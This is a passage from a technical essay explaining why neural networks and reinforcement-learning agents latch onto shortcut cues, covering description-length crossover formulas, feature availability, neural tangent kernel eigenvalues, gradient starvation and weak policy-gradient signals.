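where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and the sum runs over all the images. A label to which the rule gave probability 0.95 costs 0.07 bits, and one to which it gave probability 0.05 costs 4.32 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes this two-part code as a form of Occam's razor, since a complicated rule is worth its bits only if it shortens the rest of the message enough. Ordinary training doesn't charge a network for L(p). Marty and colleagues' hypothesis is that trained networks nevertheless behave approximately as if they were minimizing the total.

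The cost of the rule is paid once, and the cost of the corrections grows with the number of examples. Let the robust rule take L_r bits to describe and c_r bits per example to correct, and let the shortcut take L_s and c_s. The totals are equal when L_r + N·c_r = L_s + N·c_s, which gives

N* = (L_r − L_s) / (c_s − c_r)

If the robust rule is longer but more accurate, it gives a shorter message than the shortcut only when there are more than N* examples.

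Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robust rule is always right and takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut's cue is right 95% of the time, correcting its errors takes 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.286 bits per example, so the robust rule gives the shorter total description after about 7,000 examples. At 99%, the corrections take 0.081 bits per example and the switch happens after about 25,000 examples. At 99.9%, it happens after about 175,000. If the cue is always right, there are no errors to correct, and the shortcut gives the shorter description for any number of examples.

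The last case matches the digits and photographs, where both halves agreed on every training image. It also describes the wall behind the coin, provided the wall is simpler to detect. If the coin were simpler, the same formula would favour the coin from the start, and the perfect correlation would be harmless.

The formula may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept relying on a cue with 95% accuracy. The cue failed only when its value was close to zero, so that value indicated which examples were doubtful. One example in ten was doubtful, and each of those took one bit to label, an average of 0.1 bits per example. Without the cue, a network that ignored the slabs would need a full bit for every label. When the cue is present, it therefore takes roughly ten times as much data before using the slabs saves more bits than describing them requires. A training set can easily be large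 enough for that without the cue but too small with it.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to sort small images of handwritten digits into those below 5 and those of 5 or more. In one experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, while its colour did so for 75% of the images. By the formula, relying on colour adds 0.81 bits per image. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on many relied on shape. When the researchers made colour less reliable, networks needed fewer training images to switch to shape.

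In the other experiment, by contrast, more data made the network generalize worse. The researchers gave 15% of the images the wrong label for their shape, so shape predicted the label 85% of the time. The images came in equal numbers from two sources. In one source green meant a low label and red a high one, and in the other the colours were reversed, so colour alone did not predict the label. Each image also had a watermark, a column of black and white pixels along its right edge, drawn from 50 patterns used only for its source. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify an image's source and then use its colour to predict the label, even when the label was wrong for the shape.

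Memorizing the watermark patterns takes many bits and saves about 0.61 bits per image. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more, though the watermarks would not help with images from a new source. Larger sets of patterns delayed the switch. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can sometimes protect a robust rule, because learning the complex cue does not yet save more bits than it takes.

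This is compatible with the finding that more levels make level-specific cues less useful, because adding images is different from adding sources. With more images from the same two sources, memorizing the same 100 patterns accounts for more labels, whereas more sources would add patterns to memorize. In the coin game, longer play on the same 200 levels would correspond to more images, and new levels, each with its own towers, would correspond to more sources.

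### Is "simple" only a name for what the network learned?

A sceptic can object that researchers often call a feature simple after seeing that a network used it. With several measures to choose from, somebody could find one in the table by which any of the tower rules counts as simple, so the explanation would fit whichever rule the agent learned.

Marty and colleagues answer this by measuring each feature's description length before the features compete. They take one feature, such as colour, and shuffle all the others, so that only colour predicts the label. They then train new networks on larger and larger samples and record how many bits each network needs to encode labels it hasn't yet seen. This number falls as the samples grow, and the total excess over its final level is the description length. If networks needed 1,000 examples to learn a feature, and used an average of half a bit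 more than the final level on each, the feature's description length would be 500 bits.

They then tested the account by using these separate measurements to predict the amount of data at which a network trained on all the features would switch from one to another. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

The measurement defines a simple feature as one that a given kind of network learns from few examples, so it has to be repeated for each architecture and training method. A network that has already learned to recognize coins from other data would need fewer bits for the coin, and Marty and colleagues suggest that this is why pretraining can help. The measurement also requires a list of candidate features that can each be shuffled separately, which was possible with digits, colours and watermarks. Finally, the account treats the network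 as using one feature at a time, but the real networks changed over gradually and used both features near the switching point.

### From labels to rewards

Marty and colleagues tested classifiers trained on independent, labeled examples. A reward-trained agent's examples are neither independent nor labeled, so the crossover formula can't be applied to it directly.

An agent that plays the same 200 levels repeatedly doesn't see independent examples. If a cue fails in ten of these levels, it fails in the same ten every time, so the agent could keep the cue and memorize ten exceptions. At 50 bits per exception, this would take 500 bits, against 2,000 for the robust rule in the illustration above. With new levels in every round, the list of exceptions would keep growing. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), people who learned without a planned sequence of examples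 similarly picked up a simple rule that covered most cases first and its exceptions only later. Training that went from simple to complex examples weakened this tendency considerably. The order of experience may matter for agents too, since their early rounds look very different from their later ones.

Reward also carries less information than a label, because it only scores the answer the agent tried. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot policies that take images and instructions, estimates that an episode with a single final reward supplies roughly the same number of bits regardless of the episode's length. In supervised learning, the number of bits grows with the length of the episode.

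Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the difference in a small language model. They trained it on three-digit addition, either by supervised training on the correct answers or with GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples several answers and reinforces the better ones. Accuracy was about the same, but the model stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples with supervised training and about 57 with GRPO. They also planted secret two-digit codes in another task. The model stored 92% of the codes' bits with supervised training and none with GRPO, because it almost never guessed the codes. For a code that appeared 64 times in the training data, it made 1,536 attempts and guessed correctly at most ten times.

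An agent that runs to the wall may have the same difficulty. If the coin is on a ledge in a few levels, running to the wall earns nothing there, but the agent can't learn where to go from the missing reward. It has to reach the coin some other way before training can reinforce doing so. The crossover could come much later than the formula suggests. But Tan and colleagues found that reward does store answers the model already produces often, so an agent that sometimes stumbles on the coin has a much better chance of learning to go to it.

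Mistakes are also measured differently in the two settings. A classifier's usual training loss is the same quantity as the length of the corrections in the two-part code. An agent's mistakes instead lower its return. If following the wall adds a detour of 20 steps before the runner reaches the coin, the return might fall from 0.45 to 0.37, and the formula does not convert that difference into bits per example.

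Finally, a policy with simple actions can still require complex visual processing. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures complexity by how much information an agent's actions carry about its situation. In two small grid games, agents needed more complex policies to earn higher returns. An agent that always steps right scores zero, so "move right" is a simple policy in this sense. An agent that jumps in exactly half of all situations scores one bit per step, whether a red light or a barely visible pit triggers the jump.

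*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) measures a policy's simplicity by counting the bits needed to write it down, or the boundaries between situations that call for different actions. The result depends on how the policy is encoded. "Go towards the coin" takes one comparison if the encoding starts from the coordinates of the runner and the coin, but if it starts from pixels, the description also has to include a way of finding the coin.

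A measure of simplicity based on actions alone can't distinguish the agent that heads for the coin from the one that heads for the wall, because the two act identically in training. Any difference in simplicity between them has to come from how hard it is to find a coin or a wall in the 12,288 numbers that make up each image.

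## Predictive cues and available cues

Predictivity and availability both affect whether a network relies on a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data, and availability is how easily the network can extract it. Brightening the extra pixel in the digit images made it more available. In the coin game, the coin and the wall predict reward equally well, so if agents regularly preferred the wall, availability would have to be the reason.

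In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested how networks choose between a more predictive cue and a more available one. They gave small networks 32 binary inputs. Half carried an easy feature, which a single weighted sum could read, and half carried a hard feature, which required calculating whether a count was even or odd. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The networks relied on the hard feature when the easy one was nearly useless, but preferred the easy one even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

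In another experiment, two features of each image both predicted the label perfectly. Trained networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. A linear readout from an untrained network recovered colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. The random initial filters evidently preserve some features better than others.

### A generator with separate controls

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data in which they could adjust predictivity and availability independently. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers. One, z_s, is the potential shortcut, and the other, z_c, is the "core" feature, which is at least as predictive. Each number comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on +μ for one label and −μ for the other. The sign of the number is the best guess at the label from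 that feature alone, and its predictivity ρ is the probability that this guess is right:

ρ = Φ(μ)

where Φ(μ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below μ. A predictivity of 0.90 requires μ ≈ 1.28, and 0.85 requires μ ≈ 1.04.

The network never receives the two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the feature's amplification, which stands for its size, its strength or the number of places where it is repeated. The second control, nesting, passes a feature through a chosen number of random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input, so that the network has to undo those layers to recover it. Neither control changes how well the hidden number predicts the label.

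Some use of the shortcut is reasonable, because it adds a little evidence. In the main experiments the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the best possible classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut, and is right 90.7% of the time instead of 90%. To see what a trained network does, the researchers test it on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. They score how closely its answers follow the sign of z_s, minus how closely they follow the sign of z_c. This reliance is +1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core. Then

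shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

### Availability against predictivity

The standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units and trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, it relied more on the more amplified one. Hermann and colleagues report that, with enough amplification, networks can rely more on a less predictive cue. Their example is a cue with predictivity 0.85, amplified 64 times as much as a core feature with predictivity 0.90.

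The score measures excess reliance, so "prefer" here means relying on the cue more than the best classifier does. With these predictivities, the best classifier has a reliance of about −0.67. A network with a bias of 0.53, the value reported for one trained network, would still follow the core slightly more than the cue in this setting, but it would rely on the cue far more than it should.

With the data held at those values, the bias grew with the number of layers. Whether larger networks generally rely more on cues is a separate question. In networks with two hidden layers, when the features were equally predictive and the amplification was 32-fold, the bias was larger with ReLU or tanh units than with linear ones. A single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a clear bias, while the linear version had little. When both features had the same amplification but the core feature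 lay behind more nonlinear layers, networks relied more on the shallower cue, as expected, although this result comes from only three runs per setting.

### Pixel footprint

The simplest way to amplify a feature in an image is to make it larger. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on images that each contained two features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. They then combined features from different classes, so that the network had to classify each image by one or the other. Its preference for a feature rose roughly in line with the number of pixels the feature covered, and swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the preferences. After controlling for size and noise, they found no preference for colour, shape or texture as such.

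They also revisited a well-known finding that image classifiers favour texture over shape. In the usual test images, the misleading texture covers the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. Masking the area outside the object raised the share of answers based on shape from 21.4% to 66.3%. A similar difference in coverage might explain why shape had more influence in Brown and Young's mazes and colour had more in those of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, but this is only a guess.

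Hermann and colleagues repeated their experiment with images of a circle and a square, whose colours encoded the two hidden numbers. They enlarged the circle from 400 pixels to as much as five times that area. When the two shapes were equally predictive, ResNet-18's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large, the bias remained even if the circle was less predictive than the square.

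They then used photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird indicated the right label 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird improved accuracy on these images, but a larger bird also covers more of the background, so that result alone doesn't show which change helped. Removing patches of the background or turning it grey also improved accuracy, without changing the bird. Blurring the background or adding noise had similar effects.

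### Why a large signal is learned first

The usual mathematical explanation starts from how training on one image changes a network's output on another. Let f(x) be the output for image x, and ∇f(x) its derivatives with respect to the weights. Training on image x′ moves the weights a small distance along ∇f(x′). This changes the output on x by an amount proportional to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

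where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. K is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the two images act on the output through the same weights, so that what the network learns from one carries over to the other. In an ordinary network K changes during training, but in an infinitely wide one it stays at its initial value. Training then depends on a fixed measure of similarity between images.

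For a set of training images, K is a square table with one row and one column per image. Mathematicians can break such a table into eigenvectors, which here are patterns of error across the images. Training shrinks each pattern without changing its shape, at a speed set by the pattern's eigenvalue λ. With squared error and a learning rate η, the fraction of a pattern's initial error left after t steps is

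exp(−ηλt)

Patterns with large eigenvalues therefore disappear first. For a linear model, K is the dot product of two images, so a feature that has large values or fills many pixels contributes a lot to K and gets a large eigenvalue.

In the two-feature data, the cue again has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core 0.90. If we amplify the cue eight times, a linear model has two relevant eigenvalues, about 134.5 and 0.84. The fast pattern, which has the larger eigenvalue, consists almost entirely of the cue. The slow one corrects this by moving weight from the cue to the core. The table below shows training with η = 0.001 and all weights starting at zero. Its last two columns give the change in output for one unit of z_s or z_c.

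| Steps | Error left in the fast pattern | Error left in the slow pattern | Effect of the cue | Effect of the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 92% | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 43% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 0% | 1.5% | 0.16 | 0.37 |

After 100 steps, the model relies almost entirely on the cue. By the end, it favors the core over the cue by 2.5 to 1, the same ratio as the best classifier.

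### When size stops mattering

The final effects would be the same if the cue were 64 times as large instead of eight times. The model would compensate by giving it a smaller weight, though it would take longer to get there. This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which a second dial with doubled readings contributed four times as much to the push, no matter how long training lasted.

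The two dials always agree, whereas in the two-feature data the cue and the core sometimes point to different labels. These disagreements produce the slow correction. As they become rarer and smaller, the second eigenvalue falls. With perfect agreement, the eigenvalue is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the correction never happens. A cue amplified eight times then permanently contributes 64 times as much as the core, as with the dials.

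In a linear model, a cue's scale matters if training stops early or if the cue never disagrees with the cause. The wall behind the coin is a cue that never disagrees. If the designers moved the coin in a few levels, the data would eventually determine the weights, but a short training run could still produce an agent that mostly follows the wall.

### What the theorems cover

Hermann and colleagues use the kernel to analyse networks with one hidden layer. They rescale one feature slightly and measure how much the pattern of the network's predictions changes. For linear networks they prove that this sensitivity is the same for both features, whatever their amplifications. For ReLU networks, the cue's sensitivity minus the core's has the same sign as

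α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²

If the features are equally predictive, the ReLU network is always more sensitive to the more amplified one. If the cue's predictivity is 0.85 and the core's is 0.90, the cue needs only about 1.24 times the core's amplification to have more influence.

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, and lets the spread of examples within each class shrink towards zero. Simulations with 50 training examples and the exact ReLU kernel showed the same trend. The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its strength, because the difference between the two features appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure.

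The linear theorem is also easy to read too much into. If the spread within each class shrinks to zero, the cue and the core never disagree, as with the two dials. The linear solution in the proof weights each feature in proportion to its amplification. Rescaling a feature doesn't change the pattern of predictions on the training data, but the larger feature would still dominate on an image where the features conflicted. The low bias of linear networks in the experiments is probably due more to disagreements between cue and core in the training data than to the property the theorem describes.

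### Spread within clusters

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption of a tiny spread. They study a cue that is right for most of the training images and wrong for a minority. The images form clusters, such as water birds on water and water birds on land. Suppose cluster k contains a share π_k of the images, its centre lies at distance m_k from the origin, and the variance within every cluster is σ². If the centres lie at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k in a linear network is

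λ_k = σ² + π_k m_k²

The top eigenfunctions (the counterpart of eigenvectors for continuous data) therefore correspond to large clusters, where the cue holds, and the network learns these eigenfunctions first. Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small convolutional ReLU network, whose top features responded to the background in the bird images and to an artificial patch in images of handwritten digits.

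The preference also survives after training has converged. With squared error, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

π_k m_k / (σ² + π_k m_k²)

Suppose all the centres lie at distance 1, and one cluster holds 45% of the images while another holds 5%. If the variance is 0.01, their weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the minority cluster has nearly as much influence as the majority one. If the variance is 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. Putting weight on a direction turns the spread of all the images along it into output errors. The benefit outweighs these errors for a direction that helps with 45% of the images, but mostly not for one that helps with only 5%.

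Moving a cluster's centre further out raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight. Lim and colleagues list this as a limitation of using eigenvalues to judge a cue's final influence. But the cluster's contribution also depends on the distance m_k. The weight multiplied by m_k is the output at the cluster's centre, which rises towards 1 as the centre moves out. By contrast, Hermann and colleagues amplify a feature's random variation along with its signal, so a linear model can cancel the amplification completely.

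Earlier work attributed shortcut learning to the margin, the distance by which an output falls on the correct side of the decision boundary. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as correct outputs grow, and gradient descent enlarges them most easily through a strong cue. One remedy penalises the squared size of the output. Lim and colleagues prove that in a linear network trained on squared error, this penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor and leaves the decision boundary unchanged. With cross-entropy and a very strong penalty, the boundary approaches the one that squared error gives. Squared error already favours the majority cue when the clusters are spread out, so controlling the margin can't remove that preference, though it may still reduce whatever part of the problem comes from cross-entropy.

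For real images, a set of labels counts as more available the better it lines up with the kernel's top eigenvectors. In images of digits with a patch in the corner, the patch's availability rose as its size increased from one pixel to 7 by 7. Prior training could reverse which cue was more available. On photographs in which most cats were dark and most dogs bright, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on the animals' colour. One that had already learned to recognize dogs and cats from other images relied more on the species, and for that network the true labels were also more available than the colour labels.

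The availability measure can miss a cue. When the researchers shrank the birds in the land-and-water images, an initially untrained network first learned to answer "land bird" for every image, because most of the training birds were land birds. Its later answers matched the background labels better than the true labels, even though the background labels had lower availability.

### Timer, scenery and a small coin

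Applying these results to an agent that learns from reward is mostly inference. Suppose the coin covers 16 pixels of the 64-by-64 screen and the wall covers 320. If both stayed in fixed places with equal brightness, the wall would contribute 20 times as much as the coin to the output of a linear model whose weights start at zero. Each object's contribution is proportional to its number of pixels and to the square of their brightness. A convolutional network is not linear, and its filters can find a coin in many positions, so the figure of 20 only roughly indicates the expected direction of the bias.

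The scenery covers even more of the screen, but it becomes less predictive as levels are added. The timer is small, but it stays in the same corner, which probably makes it easier to read than a moving coin of similar size. In a small set of levels, it also predicts the right moves very well. This is consistent with the behavior of the Pong agent, which used the frame counter heavily although it could also see the playing field.

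*Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) provides direct evidence that size affects learning from reward. Leibo and colleagues put an agent called UNREAL in front of a simulated computer monitor inside a 3D game and rewarded it for completing visual tests by looking at the right target. The agent learned faster about large targets than small ones, and size and contrast affected it in ways they did not affect people. Adding a simple model of foveal vision, which gives the centre of gaze more detail, as in the human eye, improved the agent's results on these tests and in games of laser tag.

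*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar effect for a policy gradient method in a ball game against an opponent. Agents needed about 3 million steps to converge with normal-sized objects and roughly 5 million when all the objects were smaller. Object size also affected which objects the agents appeared to attend to, but the paper warns that its attention measure may be sensitive to size.

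Neither experiment made an agent choose between a large cue and a small cause. Brown and Young's mazes come closer, because the colour and shape of a goal object predicted reward equally well in training. Of all the features, the cross shape had the most influence on what agents later pursued, and black had the least. That looks like a difference in availability, but it's unclear from the experiment whether pixel count, contrast or something else caused it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, as one would expect if the red and green colour grids were about equally available.

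The kernel argument applies best to an agent's value function, which training fits to numerical returns much as it fits a classifier to labels. This similarity holds only while the policy stays fixed. Once the policy improves, the agent sees different images and gets different returns, so the eigenvalues change and training may never reach the slow correction from relying on the cue to relying on the cause.

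## How a cue learned first slows the learning of others

A network can correct its reliance on a cue only while it still makes errors, and a cue that works well soon leaves few errors. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this problem gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In gradient starvation, a feature loses its learning signal because another feature already gives the right output. They studied classifiers, and nearly all the evidence since also comes from supervised learning.

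### A strong cue and a weak one

Suppose a network chooses between two labels by adding up two readings. The strong cue reads +3 for one label and −3 for the other, and the weak cue reads +1 or −1. Both are always right. With weights w₁ and w₂, the network's score for the right label (the logit) is u = 3w₁ + w₂, and it gives that label the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

With cross-entropy, each training step raises w₁ in proportion to 3(1 − p) and w₂ in proportion to 1 − p. If both weights start at zero, the strong cue therefore contributes nine times as much to the output as the weak one, or 90% of the total. When the logit reaches 5, the network assigns the right label a probability of 99.3%. Removing the strong cue then lowers the logit to 0.5 and the probability to 62%.

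The weak cue isn't hard to learn. If the network had trained on it alone for the same number of steps, the logit would have reached 2.6 and the certainty 93%. The weak cue's weight grows more slowly when the strong cue is present because the updates to both weights are multiplied by the same factor, 1 − p. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.0067 by the time the logit is 5, mostly because of the strong cue. It never reaches zero, so the weak cue's weight keeps growing, but its contribution to the logit would need more than a billion times as many steps to reach 2.6.

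### Common and rare features

Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a version of this for features that differ in frequency. One feature occurs in every example of a class, another occurs in only a share λ of them, and neither occurs in the other class. Training stops once the network reaches a chosen confidence on every example of the class. Wherever the two features occur together, the common one has already reduced the error, and the rare feature's logit ends up at most λ times the common feature's. This limits how confident the network can be about an example that contains only the rare feature:

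| Share of examples with the rare feature | Limit after training to 99% | Limit after training to 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

A rare feature also gets fewer updates, but that explains little of the gap. In a one-layer model, a feature that occurred alone in a tenth of the examples would reach about 99.9% in the time a constant feature takes to reach 99.99%. The rare feature is limited to 72% because it shares its examples with a feature the network has already learned. The proof makes strong assumptions, including that the two classes activate separate hidden units from the start.

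The researchers then tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs, brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. A standard network classified the altered images perfectly in both training and testing, but its accuracy on the original test photographs was 43.2%, which is worse than guessing. They concluded that brightness had starved every other feature. But brightness also covers the whole picture, which makes it highly available, and they didn't report the gradients reaching the other features. The experiment shows that the network relied on brightness, but it doesn't establish that starvation was the reason.

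### A formal definition

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined the effect for any pair of features. Their features are the error patterns of the neural tangent kernel, with signs adjusted for the labels, and a feature's squared strength s² is its eigenvalue. The response z to a feature measures how much of the trained network's output follows that pattern. Feature i starves feature j if

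dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

where the star marks the end of training. In words, making feature i stronger lowers the network's final response to feature j.

Their theorem shows that this happens when feature i is the stronger feature and certain other conditions hold. The network must be linearized, meaning so wide that its kernel stays constant, and must train on two labels with cross-entropy and a small weight penalty. The two features must also be slightly coupled, so that each belongs mainly to its own examples but is weakly present in the other's.

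In an illustration with only two training examples, Pezeshki and colleagues kept one feature's strength at 2 and raised the other's from 2 to 6. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the response to the strengthened feature rose from 1.46 to 3.62, and the response to the other fell from 0.21 to 0.16.

This definition is narrower than the original idea. Two cues that always keep the same ratio, such as the readings of 3 and 1, form a single pattern, so the definition can't compare them. It also describes the end of training, not the gradients during training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* points out that Pezeshki and colleagues don't explicitly show gradients shrinking over time.

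*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measures this effect in supervised networks that combine images with another kind of data. The gradient reaching the image part of the network rose sharply, then faded early as the network used the dominant kind of data to reduce the shared error. Adding a training objective that isolated the gradients kept the image part learning.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026), a study of transformers, the networks behind language models, uses the term more loosely. It approximates the loss by a quadratic function and shows that directions with high curvature, linked to syntax, dominate the gradient. But with such a loss and plain gradient descent, learning the syntax doesn't take signal away from the semantic directions, which are slow either way, like the slow eigenvectors of the previous section.

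### The two moons

Pezeshki and colleagues' best-known example has two crescents of points, one for each label. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. The researchers then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate them. Now the network relied on horizontal position alone, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard methods against overfitting didn't help.

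Simplicity bias would also predict a straight boundary here. To find out whether the fading signal mattered, the researchers changed the loss and left the network alone. Their method, called spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the outputs:

loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−u)) + (λ/2) Σ u²

where the sums run over the training examples. A network can reduce its error on an example either by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. The penalty makes extra confidence expensive. For any single example, the best logit is the one at which 1 − p = λu. With λ = 0.1 this is about 1.6, or 84% certainty.

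The spectral decoupling penalty pushes all the network's outputs towards the same size. A straight boundary can't give outputs of equal size, because points farther from it get larger outputs. With the penalty, the network learned the curved boundary. It was evidently already capable of learning the curve, but ordinary training had pushed it too weakly in that direction.

But the penalty acts only on the combined output of the cues with readings of 3 and 1, so the strong cue still supplies 90% of it. With λ = 0.1, removing the strong cue leaves a certainty of just 54%. A linear model therefore needs another remedy for a cue that never disagrees with the cause. This is consistent with Lim and colleagues' finding that controlling the margin can't remove every preference for a cue.

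### Coloured digits and faces

Pezeshki and colleagues also tried the penalty on images with a cue that usually matches the label. In one task, networks sorted handwritten digits into low and high. Colour matched the label for 90% of the images in one part of the training data and 80% in the other, but for only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong for the digit's shape, so a network using shape alone could score at most 75%. Networks scored 23.7% on the test images with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling.

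When the images contained only the colours and no digits, both networks still followed colour, but the network trained with the penalty was much less confident than the ordinary one, which was completely confident. The penalty had let the network learn enough about shape to outweigh colour, though it still used the colour cue.

Starvation can't fully explain the original failure. Colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so any method that fitted those labels well would have favoured colour. Spectral decoupling fitted them less well, with training accuracy falling from 91.1% to 70.0%. The researchers also used the test images to choose its settings, and they caution that the result mainly shows that the penalty gives some control over which features a network learns.

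The other task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, so being male was a strong cue for dark hair. With ordinary training, accuracy was 94.6% on average and 40.4% on the worst group. A variant of spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. Its four settings were tuned for accuracy on the worst group, so this version also required knowing which images broke the correlation.

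### The signal under reward

An agent's learning signal also fades as it succeeds, but unlike a classifier's, it is weak before success too. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and earns 1 point for one of them and nothing for the other. Let π be the probability of the rewarded action and u its logit. The expected return is π, so the advantage is 1 − π for the rewarded action and −π for the other. Raising u changes the log probabilities of the two actions by 1 − π and −π. Averaging over how often the agent takes each action gives

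π · (1 − π)(1 − π) + (1 − π) · (−π)(−π) = π(1 − π)

For a classifier with the same output, the cross-entropy gradient is 1 − π. The policy gradient has the extra factor π because the agent has to try the rewarded action to learn from it. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) derived the same two factors for a simple problem with several situations and actions.

If the agent's readings of the cues are 3 and 1, the policy gradient splits the output between them 90 to 10, just as cross-entropy does. Starting from even odds, the policy gradient takes only about 4% longer than cross-entropy to raise the probability of the rewarded action to 99.3%. At that point, about one action in 150 goes unrewarded, and nearly all of the remaining signal comes from those failures. But from a starting probability of 1%, the policy gradient takes about 19 times as long as cross-entropy to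 reach even odds.

These factors depend on how an algorithm scales its advantages. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares many of the scaling methods used for language models. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the reward, which turns the factor into √(π(1 − π)). MaxRL divides it by the average reward, which gives 1 − π, as in cross-entropy.

| Probability of the rewarded action | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | Cross-entropy or MaxRL |
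|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

GRPO strengthens the learning signal when the success rate is very low or very high, so a cue that already works should slow the learning of other features somewhat less than it would under a plain policy gradient. No one seems to have tested this prediction.

The effect of a weak early signal is much better documented. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced MaxRL, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on ImageNet's thousand classes, with a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 for any other. A plain policy gradient made hardly any progress, even with many guesses per image, while cross-entropy improved steadily. MaxRL came close to cross-entropy when it had enough guesses.

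*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result, which covers any number of actions and rewards other than 0 and 1. The expected gradient for an input becomes very small when the reward hardly varies under the current policy, whether the average reward is good or bad. If the runner in the coin game takes the same detour nearly every time and earns 0.37, training barely moves it towards the route worth 0.45.

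To check whether unlucky sampling was the cause, the researchers ran small experiments with exactly computed gradients. Reward training still failed to raise the reward on inputs where it varied little, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. In a simplified model, the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/SD² with reward training, where SD is the initial standard deviation of the reward, but only as log(1/SD) with supervised training.

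*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses the term for a different problem, in which a whole question loses its training signal, rather than one feature losing it to another. If GRPO's answers to a question all succeed or all fail, every answer's reward equals the group's average, so the gradient is zero. In one run with four answers per question, this happened in 69% of the groups.

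### When learning one thing undoes another

Two situations that call for different actions can interfere with each other more directly. In Schaul and colleagues' smallest example, an agent meets two situations equally often, and they reward different actions. The agent has one weight for each situation and one that shifts its preference in both. If it chooses correctly 50% of the time in one situation and 10% in the other, the combined policy gradient lowers the 10% further, because the situation with the stronger signal mostly determines how the shared weight changes. Training with cross-entropy would instead improve the agent's choices in both situations.

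The agent eventually learns the neglected situation, but only after a long plateau, because it now rarely succeeds there. In versions with eight situations, the agents typically learned the last several one at a time, each after a longer plateau than the one before. Making 10% of the actions random reduced the problem because the agent then kept trying the neglected action.

This effect differs from gradient starvation between two cues that both give the right answer, but the two effects could compound in the coin game. While going to the wall earns the reward in most levels, the agent gets little training signal to follow the coin. If a few levels have the coin on a ledge, training on all the others may also make the agent less likely to climb there.

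### Learning values

When an agent fits a value function by squared error, the weight on a reading x changes in proportion to (G − V)·x, where G is the observed return and V is the current estimate. This update has no factor π, so it is largest when the estimate is furthest off, and the agent can still learn accurate values for a poor policy from that policy's returns.

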